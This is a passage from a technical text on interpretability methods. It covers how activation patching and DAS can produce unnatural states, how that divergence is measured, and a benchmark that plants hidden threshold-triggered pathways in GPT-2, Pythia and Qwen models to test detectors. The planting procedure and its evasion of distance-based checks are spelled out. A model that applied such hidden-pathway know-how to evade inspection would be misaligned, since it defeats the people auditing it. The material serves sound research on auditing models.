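The output is 0, as the hypothesis predicts, and the same test succeeds for every pair of inputs. Each patched activation is one that the network produces on a real input with the matching value of $b$. The hypothesis is still wrong about the later layers, because the alignment map, not the network, compares the two bits.

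This experiment would get a perfect score on a measure of divergence. Restricting the map to rotations would prevent the error, since no rotation can compute whether two bits differ. But it wouldn't help with the copying network, where patching a single direction was enough to create a state that activated the dormant pathway.

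## Measuring divergence and training interventions to reduce it

In the copying network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) is easy to recognize as unnatural because the middle value is 0 on every real input. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so nobody can check them by eye. Grant and colleagues measured how far common interventions move activations away from natural ones. They also identified when such divergence undermines a conclusion, and proposed a change to DAS training that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones.

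### Why swaps leave the natural region

In the earlier example of natural states that fill a disc of radius $r$, one swap of a coordinate produced a state $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. No swap can go further. With the centre at the origin, take any recipient $a = (a_1, a_2)$ and donor $b = (b_1, b_2)$ from the disc. Swapping in the donor's second coordinate gives $\hat h = (a_1, b_2)$, and

$$\lVert\hat h\rVert^2 = a_1^2 + b_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 \;\le\; 2r^2$$

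The patched state lands outside the disc whenever $a_1^2 + b_2^2 > r^2$.

How often this happens depends on where the natural states lie within the disc. If they fill it evenly, a swap between two random states lands outside with probability $\tfrac12 - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9%. If they all lie on the edge, half of all swaps land outside the disc, and nearly all the others land in its interior, where this class has no natural states either.

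In both cases the two coordinates have zero correlation, so a researcher who checked only for correlation would wrongly conclude that they can be swapped freely. Swaps can produce states outside the region because the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other. For example, a state with $a_1 = r$ must have $a_2 = 0$.

In their general result, Grant and colleagues prove that a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, is safe only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. To see why, suppose that no swap ever leaves the region. Take any value that the first coordinate takes in the region and any value that the second takes. One state has the first value, another has the second, and a swap combines them, so the region must contain a state with both. Repeating this step for each further coordinate shows that the region contains every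 combination of the values its coordinates can take. Because the region is convex, the values of each coordinate form an unbroken interval, and all combinations of values from these intervals make a box.

Some non-convex sets are safe too. For example, once the 20-degree rotation is undone, the small True/False network has the natural states (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and any swap between two of them gives one of the four. The theorem guarantees that at least one pair of states fails in every other convex region, but it doesn't determine how many pairs fail or whether the failures affect the output.

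### Measuring three kinds of intervention

To find out how much divergence occurs in practice, Grant and colleagues used the *earth mover's distance* (EMD). This is the smallest average distance that points in one set have to travel to turn it into another set. Turning {0, 2} into {1, 3}, for example, means moving each point by 1, so the distance is 1. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so the researchers subtracted that difference:

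$$\text{divergence} = \text{EMD}(H, \hat H) - \text{EMD}(H, H')$$

Here $H$ and $H'$ are separate samples of natural activations, and $\hat H$ is a sample of altered ones.

| Intervention | Model and place | Altered states in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting a mean-difference vector | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts at four token positions |
| Rebuilding the activation with a sparse autoencoder | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 reconstructions |
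| Boundless DAS | Alpaca, at the layer used in *Interpretability at Scale* | 1,000 patched activations |

The mean-difference experiment repeats earlier work on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. Its natural comparison states come from prompts where the entities are actually arranged the other way round, which makes this the most demanding of the three comparisons.

All three methods produced states further from the natural sample than a second natural sample was. The paper plots the distances but doesn't give their values, and raw distances from different models and layers are hard to compare anyway because the activations differ in size. So the measurements support the claim that divergence is common, but they don't support a ranking of the methods.

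Rebuilding each activation from the autoencoder's features moved it away from its natural values, even though no feature had been edited. An experiment that deletes a feature from a rebuilt activation therefore starts from an unnatural state. Comparing the result with the intact model mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of the rebuilding.

A small EMD is limited evidence of naturalness because EMD compares whole sets of states. Suppose an intervention gave every singular subject the activation of a plural one, and vice versa. With equal numbers of each, the altered set would match the natural set, and the EMD would be close to zero. Every state would be jointly natural, but the EMD would not show whether each one fits the sentence that received it.

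The distance can also hide a large change in a single direction. In 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, two independent natural states are typically about 90.5 apart. Moving one of them by 2 along a dormant direction, as the patch in the copying network did, raises that distance by only about 0.02. Such a move could switch on a hidden pathway while barely changing the average distance.

Grant and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. They plotted the mean-difference results for layer 10 because it had the lowest EMD of all layers, but noted that the EMD didn't always match how divergent the states looked when plotted along their two main directions of variation. They later added measures based on nearest neighbours, planes fitted to nearby states, and estimated density. Researchers have since planted hidden pathways in pretrained models to test whether such measures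 can also detect a harmful state.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence can't affect the output at all. The *null-space* of a weight matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector to an activation changes nothing after the multiplication, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues use

$$W = \begin{bmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & -2\end{bmatrix},\qquad v = \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

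The activations (3, 1) and (4, 2) both give $Wh = (2, 4)$, so the later layers receive the same input from either, even if the network never produces (4, 2). Nonlinear functions allow more changes that have no effect. For example, a ReLU unit outputs 0 for every negative input, so moving its input from −1 to −5 doesn't change its output. Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* when it stays within this *behavioral null-space*, the set of changes that leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

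Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that does affect the output. Suppose the next layer depends only on whether a coordinate $b$ is positive. On real inputs, $b$ lies between 1 and 2 when another variable is low, and between 3 and 4 when it is high. A swap can combine a high value of that variable with $b = 1.5$, a pair that never occurs naturally. Since $b$ is still positive, the output stays the same.

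*Pernicious* divergence activates a hidden pathway, so that an intervention succeeds or fails through computation the network doesn't naturally use. It can also leave the output correct in the tested context but change it in another.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher concludes from the experiment. Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim to have found *a* pathway that does something from the claim to have found *the* pathway that does it. The misleading patch in the copying network supports only the first claim, because moving the activation along that direction controls the output, but on real inputs the signal travels elsewhere.

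The null-space example shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. With the activation (3, 1), the first row of $W$ computes 3 − 1, and after the addition it computes 4 − 2. The result is still 2, so a claim about what the layer outputs still holds, but a claim about how much each coordinate contributes to that output would be wrong because both contributions have changed.

Directions need not be dormant to mislead. An appendix gives a layer that makes its decision from the sign of

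$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

On natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and the decision depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The recipient (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$, and the donor (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the donor produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, the donor's output. $h_2$ varies from input to input, unlike a dormant direction, and affects the output when changed alone, unlike a disconnected one. Grant and colleagues think such exact balance is unlikely in practical models, and Makelov and colleagues argued the same about signals that cancel. But the example shows that a researcher can't rule out a misleading patch just by confirming that a direction varies naturally and has an effect.

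### A patch that switches on a silent unit

The paper's main example of a hidden pathway has four input values and three ReLU units. For an activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, the units output

$$\begin{aligned}u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)\end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the three outputs. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average of the class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the average of the class-B states is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference vector from B to A is $\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding $\delta$ to either class-B state should change its class to A.

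| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

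Both patched states score as class A, so the intervention looks like a complete success. But in case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Its input in case 1 is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the last term comes from a fourth activation value of −0.5, which no natural state has.

In case 2, unit 3 is inactive. The score comes from unit 1, which also fires for one of the natural class-A states, so a list of newly active units would show nothing suspicious. But in unit 1, the constant −0.5 cancels the contributions of the first two activation values, 0.375 and 0.125, and the remaining 0.25 comes from the fourth value. Among natural states, only a class-B state has a positive fourth value, so the patched state's class-A score depends on a value left over from class B.

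Grant and colleagues support their diagnosis by projecting the patched activation to the nearest point in the *convex hull* of the class-A states, which is the set of all weighted averages of those states. Unit 3 then becomes inactive and the score is no longer positive. They conclude that the off-manifold activation caused the flip to class A, rather than a genuine mechanism within the manifold.

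That inference doesn't follow. With two class-A states, the hull is the line of points $(t,\, 1-t,\, 1,\, 0)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The nearest point to each patched state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where $t = 0.5$. At that point, unit 1 receives $0.375 + 0.125 - 0.5 = 0$, unit 2 receives $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, and unit 3 receives $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The score is 0, so the network doesn't assign the average of its two class-A states to class A.

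The midpoint is also the only point on the line with this problem. The score is $0.5t - 0.25$ above the midpoint and $0.5 - t$ below it, so it is positive everywhere except at $t = 0.5$. The projection happens to land on the only point in the hull that isn't class A, so it would have removed the flip whether or not the flip depended on a hidden pathway. Case 2 confirms this, since its flip also disappears under projection even though unit 3 never fired.

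A more direct test is to silence only unit 3. The score then drops from 0.5 to 0 in case 1 and stays at 0.25 in case 2. The diagnosis of a hidden pathway is therefore right for case 1, but the evidence for it comes from this test, not from the projection.

### Correct now, wrong in another context

A patch can also give the right answer in every context a researcher tries and a wrong one elsewhere. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the same network, along with a context value $c$ that comes from another part of the input. The three classes now have the scores

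$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3,\qquad y_B = 0.25,\qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

The network picks the highest score, and the example counts a tie between A and B as A.

| State | A score | B score | C score | Answer for low $c$ | Changes to C when $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | A | 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | A | 1.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0 | 0.25 | $c - 1$ | B | 1.25 |
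| B, case 1, plus $\delta$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | $c - 0.5$ | A | 0.75 |

If the researcher tests only contexts with $c$ below 0.75, the patched state gives the same answer as a natural class-A state. At $c = 1$, all the natural states still give their usual answers, but the patched state's answer changes to C. Unit 3 was also active in the earlier tests and raised the C score by 0.5, but the researcher didn't notice because the C score was still too low to change the answer.

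Finding all such *dormant behavioral changes* would require trying every context, which isn't feasible. Grant and colleagues instead recommend reporting any units that become active only after an intervention, projecting altered states onto the nearby natural region, and checking whether the output flips when irrelevant features change. The first check would catch unit 3 here, but it is harder to apply to networks with smooth nonlinear functions, including many language models, because their units have no sharp boundary between on and off. The second can fail as it did in the class-A example, because a projected state can be one the network never produces and doesn't classify correctly. The third detects only changes that appear in the chosen contexts, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the natural region.

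### Training swaps to land on natural states

A researcher can look for a swap that needs no correction, instead of moving the altered state afterward. One way to do this is to add the *counterfactual latent loss* when training the DAS rotation. Ordinary DAS training rewards a rotation whenever the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. The added loss also rewards the rotation when the patched activation resembles natural activations that have the intended variable values.

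For each swap, the procedure works out which values the variables should have afterwards. If the swap should give the first variable the value $p$ and leave the second at $q$, it searches a stored collection of natural activations for those with the values $p$ and $q$. Their average is the target:

$$h_{\text{CL}} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m h^{(i)}$$

Earlier work by Grant used a single natural activation as the target ($m = 1$). The synthetic experiments in the paper use all the matching ones. With $R$ for the rotation and $D_i$ for the matrix that selects the coordinates of variable $i$, the patched activation's coordinates are $\hat z_i = D_iR\hat h$ and the target's are $z_i = D_iRh_{\text{CL}}$. The loss is

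$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}} = \sum_i\left(\tfrac12\lVert\hat z_i - z_i\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat z_i\cdot z_i}{\lVert\hat z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}\right)$$

The first term is a squared distance, and the second rewards vectors that point the same way. If each variable has one coordinate, as was the default in the synthetic experiments, the second term depends only on whether the two numbers have the same sign, so the distance provides nearly all the training signal. Training minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\,\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term.

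In the synthetic experiments, each artificial activation has two meaningful features, the first near −1 or 1 and the second near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, plus 64 dimensions of random noise. A small network learns to classify the activations into ten classes, one for each combination of the two features. The correct swap replaces one feature and leaves the other unchanged.

Suppose that DAS has learned a rotation 10 degrees away from the correct one. The recipient is (1, 3), the donor is (−1, 0), and the swap should change only the second feature, giving (1, 0). Because of the tilt, it also changes the first feature and gives (0.43, −0.25). If the boundaries between classes lie halfway between their centres, every swap between two class centres at this tilt still gives the intended answer, so output accuracy can't reveal the error. But the patched state in this example is 0.57 away from the centre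 of its class along the first feature, where natural states vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The counterfactual latent loss penalises that gap, and it keeps falling as the tilt shrinks to zero.

### How much it helped

With the ordinary DAS objective, Grant and colleagues measured an EMD of 0.032 along the two features. Training on the counterfactual latent loss alone reduced this to 0.007. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used an orthogonal map, the reduction was smaller, from 0.043 to 0.024, and interchange intervention accuracy barely changed (98.1% and 97.7%). So training on this loss produced swaps that were almost as successful without any training on the network's outputs, at least where the correct features were known to exist.

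Two details of the later experiment favour the lower figure. The researchers chose the best DAS map by accuracy but the best counterfactual latent map by EMD, which is also the measure they used to compare the two. They also used an invertible linear map, which can stretch or shrink activations as well as rotate them. Shrinking the coordinates can reduce the squared distance in the loss, although it wouldn't by itself lower an EMD measured along the original features.

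They also tested whether maps with less divergence work better on new classes. They left out two of the ten classes and divided the rest into a dense group of four and a more widely spaced group of four. They fitted each map to one group and tested it on the other. Maps trained with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better. Across 30 pooled trainings, less divergence went with higher accuracy on the other group, and the EMD accounted for 73% of the variance in that accuracy ($R^2 = 0.73$).

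The tilted rotation suggests a reason. When classes are far apart, a swap can miss its target by a wide margin and still land in the right class, so training for output accuracy does little to correct the map. When the same map is applied to classes that are closer together, the same error puts the result in the wrong class. An objective that aims for the centre of each class makes the error smaller, so the map carries less of it over to the closer classes.

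Still, the correlation doesn't show that reducing divergence improved transfer. The new loss gives the map information about where natural states with each combination of values lie, and that information could lower the EMD and improve transfer independently. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing maps that were trained with the same loss and information but happen to differ in divergence. The result also concerns two features in artificial data, a much simpler setting than a language model with thousands of dimensions and unknown variables.

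The one test on a language model used the Boundless DAS experiment with Alpaca, in which the model judges whether a price falls within a given range. Grant and colleagues report that adding the loss brought the patched activations closer to natural ones there too. This time, their target for each swap was the model's activation on one new text, which they generated so that its variables had the intended values. This works because a prompt can contain any price and any range, so a natural state exists for every combination the hypothesis involves.

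### What the target takes for granted

Averaging can cause the same problem for this loss as it did for the projection. If a researcher averaged the two class-A states in the ReLU example, the target would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0. The counterfactual latent term would then pull patched states towards a point that the network doesn't treat as class A, while the DAS term pulled them away from it. This can't happen in the synthetic data, because each class forms one compact cloud with its average in the middle. But a language model may represent the same value in several distinct ways, depending on the wording, and the average of those could be a state that no wording produces.

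Using a single natural activation as the target, as in the Alpaca test, avoids this problem, but a real activation also carries other details of its own text. Some of these may affect the coordinates under study, and there is no reason to expect the patched state to match them. Averaging removes such details. As a compromise, one could average only within groups of similar activations, or first check that the network gives the intended output when the target itself is inserted. This check takes little compute and would have ruled out the class-A average.

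A more basic limit is that the labels come from the hypothesis being tested. To find natural states "with the intended variable values", the researcher has to accept what the hypothesis assumes the variables are. In the digit audit, every small digit in the log was green. If the hypothesis is that the network uses size, the target for "small" is an average over small green digits. A network that uses only ink color would respond to such a state exactly as the size hypothesis predicts, and the patched states would look entirely natural. Low divergence is then no evidence about which of the two features the network uses.

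Separating them would require a state that is small and red. No natural activation has that combination, so there is nothing to average.

The loss also doesn't necessarily prevent the swaps that motivated it. In the copying network, the hypothesis has one variable, the input $x$, so the target for the misleading patch is the natural state for the donor's value, (5, 0, 5). The patched state (3, 2, 1) and the target both have the coefficient 3.54 along the patched direction. The distance term is therefore 0, and the loss is as low as possible even though the patch works entirely through a dormant pathway.

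This happens because a swap always copies the donor's coefficient exactly, and the loss compares only the coordinates assigned to the hypothesis's variables. The damage in (3, 2, 1) comes from how that coefficient combines with the rest of the activation, which the loss leaves out. In the synthetic data, the two variables together covered both features that affected the output, so the loss left out no error that could change it. Comparing whole activations would reveal the mismatch in the copying network, since (3, 2, 1) is 4.9 away from (5, 0, 5). But it would also penalise the correct swap of $h_3$, which leaves the harmless $h_1$ at its old value and so gives (1, 0, 5), which is 4 away.

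Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't specifically target pernicious divergence, and that they have no reliable way to distinguish it from harmless divergence. They think any divergence outside the null-space could be pernicious.

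## Hidden pathways planted in pretrained language models

To test a method for detecting pernicious divergence, a researcher needs interventions that are known to succeed through the wrong computation. Researchers can't identify these in an ordinary network, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into pretrained language models. The pathways do nothing on the benchmark's prompts, but some interventions switch them on. Because the researchers can turn the pathways off, they know which interventions depend on the pathways.

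### A unit that no benchmark prompt activates

The benchmark has two tasks with paired prompts. In the agreement task, the model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention succeeds if the model's answer changes to the one that fits the donor prompt.

The pathways start in the feed-forward block of a layer after the intervention. Let $\tilde x$ be the normalised input to that block at the prompt's last token, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. A planted unit outputs

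$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u\cdot\tilde x - b),\qquad b = \max_{x\in\mathcal D}\,(u\cdot\tilde x) + \eta\,\sigma_u$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of benchmark prompts, $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of $u\cdot\tilde x$ over those prompts, and $\eta$ is a random number between 0.05 and 0.8. The threshold $b$ is therefore always a little above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces.

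For example, if the prompts give values between −3 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and $\eta$ is 0.4, the threshold is 3.4 and the unit outputs 0 on every prompt. If an intervention pushes the value to 4.4, the unit outputs 1. Liu and Chen scale each unit so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation changes the logit difference between the two answers by about 3. They keep only prompts with a logit difference of more than 1, so a single unit can reverse a close decision. The units are guaranteed to output 0 only on the benchmark's templated prompts, and other ordinary text might activate them.

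Each modified model has 24 planted units. Half respond to directions among the 64 along which natural states vary most, so an intervention can activate them by moving too far in an ordinary direction. The other half respond to directions among the 200 with the least variation, which resemble the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Half of the units are also *confirmatory*. For instance, if high values along $u$ go with plural subjects, a confirmatory unit pushes the model towards "are". Low-variation directions carry no information about the answer, so confirmatory units there push towards a randomly chosen answer.

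The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

| Family | Destination of the output | What looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write to the residual stream | A unit that is normally at zero becomes active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | The neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of the neurons leave their natural ranges |
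| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its natural range | Only the combination of values |

In-range pathways produce states in which each neuron's value is natural but the combination of values is not. Many small shifts in the same direction can add up to a large change in the answer.

### Labels from switching the pathways off

The models are GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Interventions alter the residual stream at the subject of the sentence or at the last token. Some replace the whole activation, some add a mean-difference vector multiplied by up to 5, and the rest use distributed alignment search (DAS) to swap along a single learned direction.

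Liu and Chen run each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off. Suppose the logit difference after an intervention is +4 with them on, where a positive value favours the donor's answer. If it is +1.5 with them off, the pathways supplied 2.5 of the 4 points, which is more than half, so the intervention counts as *pathway-dominated*. If it is −1 with them off, the model would have given the other answer without the pathways, and the intervention is a *wrong-mechanism success*. Every wrong-mechanism success is also pathway-dominated, because the pathways must supply more than the whole logit difference to change its sign.

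The study covers 1,405,500 interventions, of which roughly a million are labelled. The other 400,000 or so ran in models without planted pathways.

### Distance from natural states

The obvious candidate for a detector is the distance between the altered activation and natural ones. Liu and Chen tested two such measures. One is the distance to the nearest natural activation. The other is local-PCA distance, which Grant and colleagues had used. It fits a flat surface to a group of neighbouring natural activations and measures how far the altered activation lies from that surface:

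$$D(v) = \min_i \lVert (I-P_i)(v-x_i)\rVert$$

where $v$ is the altered activation, $x_i$ is a natural one, and $P_i$ projects onto the directions in which the neighbours of $x_i$ vary.

The study scores detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.21 means the detector usually gives the genuine success the higher score.

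Among successful interventions, neither distance scored above 0.62 on any task. On the gender task, both scored below chance (0.21 to 0.46) for every model and every family, so interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen suggest that confirmatory pathways allow small, ordinary-looking changes to reverse the answer, while genuine successes often require larger ones. As a made-up example, suppose the logit difference starts at −6 and the model's own mechanism adds 2 for each unit of push along some direction. A planted pathway opens after a push of 1 and adds another 3 for each further unit. The answer then reverses at a push of 1.8 instead of 3.

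| Push | Logit difference, pathway off | Logit difference, pathway on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | Fails |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | Succeeds only because of the pathway |
| 2.5 | −1 | 3.5 | Succeeds only because of the pathway |
| 4 | 2 | 11 | Succeeds either way |

Wrong-mechanism successes have pushes between 1.8 and 3, and genuine successes have larger ones. If distance grows with the push, its AUROC for detecting wrong-mechanism successes among all successes is 0. But if failures were included, distance would identify pathway-dominated interventions perfectly, because the pathway supplies more than half of the margin whenever the push exceeds 1.8. The real results show a weaker reversal. When Liu and Chen included failures and tested nearest-neighbour distance as a detector of pathway-dominated interventions, it scored between 0.53 and 0.84.

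Treating small distances as suspicious would raise the score for silent pathways from 0.21 to 0.79 on Qwen's gender task, but lower it from 0.61 to 0.39 on Pythia-6.9B's agreement task. A researcher studying an unmodified model therefore wouldn't know whether to treat small or large distances as suspicious.

Two more elaborate measures did better in some cases, but not reliably. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82. A procedure from Grant and colleagues isolates the off-manifold part of the altered activation, adds it to natural activations from other prompts, and records the largest change in output. This procedure scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

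Distance also cannot distinguish harmful divergence from divergence that has no effect on later layers. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the interventions that depended on a planted pathway. At that threshold, the three distance measures flagged between 93% and 100% of the changes confined to the null-space, which cannot affect the output. Grant and colleagues' procedure flagged only 4% of these changes.

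### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen propose testing what happens after the intervention instead. Their *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC) measures how much of the answer's margin disappears when later neurons have to stay within their usual ranges:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each neuron in the later feed-forward blocks, record the range of its values at the last token separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
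2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its logit difference, $\text{LD}$.
3. Run the same intervention again, but clamp every later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with that answer. A value above the range becomes the top of the range, and a value below it becomes the bottom. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the clamped values.
4. Compare the new logit difference, $\text{LD}_{\text{clamped}}$, with the old one.

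The score is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD}-\text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural }|\text{LD}|}$$

Suppose a hijacked neuron normally stays between 0 and 2 when the model answers "are", and an intervention raises it to 7. Clamping returns it to 2, and the logit difference falls from 5 to −1, a drop of 6. If a typical natural margin is 4, HPC is 6/4, or 1.5. The method needs natural prompts but no labels. Null-space changes score 0 because they leave the later neurons unchanged.

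This version, *range clamping*, scored between 0.82 and 1.00 among successful interventions for the silent, hijack and distributed families. Measuring how unusual the later activations were, without clamping them, gave 0.57 to 0.94. Clamping helps because an unusual activation may have little effect on the answer.

These high scores are partly a result of how the test is designed. A silent unit's natural range is 0, so clamping it to that range switches it off, which Liu and Chen admit is "close to the operation that defines the label". They treat the silent family as a sanity check and say that all three families with visibly unusual neurons give an upper bound on how well the method works.

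Range clamping still reached only 0.83 to 0.89 for silent units on the gender task, probably because HPC measures how much margin is lost, not whether the answer changes. In the made-up example, switching off the pathway at a push of 4 removes 9 points but leaves the answer unchanged. At a push of 2, it removes only 3 points but reverses the answer. HPC would give the push of 4 the higher score, even though that case is the genuine success.

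### Pathways that stay in range

In-range pathways are a fairer test because clamping individual neurons doesn't simply undo them. For these pathways, Liu and Chen also tried a second version of HPC that, before clamping, projects each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer. The projection can remove an unusual combination of neuron values even if each value is ordinary on its own.

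The table gives AUROC among successful interventions:

| Model | Task | Local-PCA distance, all families | Range clamping, other three families | Range clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
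| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but performs close to chance on the gender task in GPT-2 and Qwen. A researcher studying an unmodified model wouldn't know which of these cases applied. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

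Some of these averages are based on little data. On GPT-2's agreement task, each of the three more visible families produced only 14 to 27 wrong-mechanism successes. The results can also vary with the hardware. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of range clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are more stable, and the larger models gave the same overall pattern with three random seeds.

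### DAS finds the planted pathways

The benchmark also shows what DAS does when a misleading route is available. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models and counted how many of its successes were pathway-dominated:

| Model | Gender, three more visible families | Gender, in-range | Agreement, three more visible families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% |
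| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% |

In the three families where single neurons show the change, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task came mainly through planted pathways. DAS used in-range pathways much less often. Liu and Chen attribute the low figures for the agreement task in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal, which makes the planted pathways less useful. The larger models used the pathways more on that task.

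Some DAS directions used the pathways without being trained on them. The researchers learned a direction in each *unmodified* model, then applied it in the modified model with swaps up to four times the usual size. In the two Pythia models, pathways dominated 39% to 63% of these directions' gender successes for the more visible families. Overshooting a genuine direction can therefore activate a hidden pathway.

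To see what happens when the genuine route is unavailable, Liu and Chen also trained a *restricted* version of DAS that could not use the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model, or the 32 directions along which natural activations at that place vary most. On GPT-2's gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with the more visible families, and every success was pathway-dominated. A researcher who saw only the outputs might have concluded that the remaining directions also encoded gender.

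On the agreement task in the Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples, but only 20% to 51% of those successes were pathway-dominated. The genuine signal for this task probably extends beyond the excluded directions. Success under a restriction is therefore not proof of a hidden pathway, which matters when interpreting the results from unmodified models.

### A penalty on later activations

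Liu and Chen tried to steer DAS away from the planted pathways by adding a penalty term to its training objective. The term measures how far later feed-forward activations are from those in natural runs with the intended answer, whereas the counterfactual latent loss compares the patched activation with natural ones. The new term can therefore penalise a patch that looks ordinary but causes unusual activity afterwards.

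They tested this only on GPT-2. The results for the gender task were:

| DAS variant | Pathway family | Success rate, no penalty | Success rate, penalty | Pathway-dominated successes, no penalty | Pathway-dominated successes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Silent | 98% | 87% | 98.5% | 4.5% |
| Unrestricted | Hijack | 94% | 88% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Unrestricted | Distributed | 96% | 89% | 100% | 4.5% |
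| Restricted | Silent | 52.5% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted | Hijack | 66% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted | Distributed | 34.5% | 30% | 100% | 92% |

With the penalty, unrestricted DAS still succeeded on almost nine in ten examples, now almost entirely through the model's own computation. The model already had a usable natural route, but nothing in ordinary DAS training favored it.

Restricted DAS had no such route. The penalty made it succeed less often, but nearly all the remaining successes still depended on the pathways. The training objective balances the penalty against getting the predicted answer, so training can still lead to unusual later activity when nothing else produces that answer. Liu and Chen advise against trusting results from restricted directions even with the penalty.

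The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty prevents DAS from exploiting in-range pathways, because in these runs none of unrestricted DAS's successes came mainly from these pathways, even without the penalty.

### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

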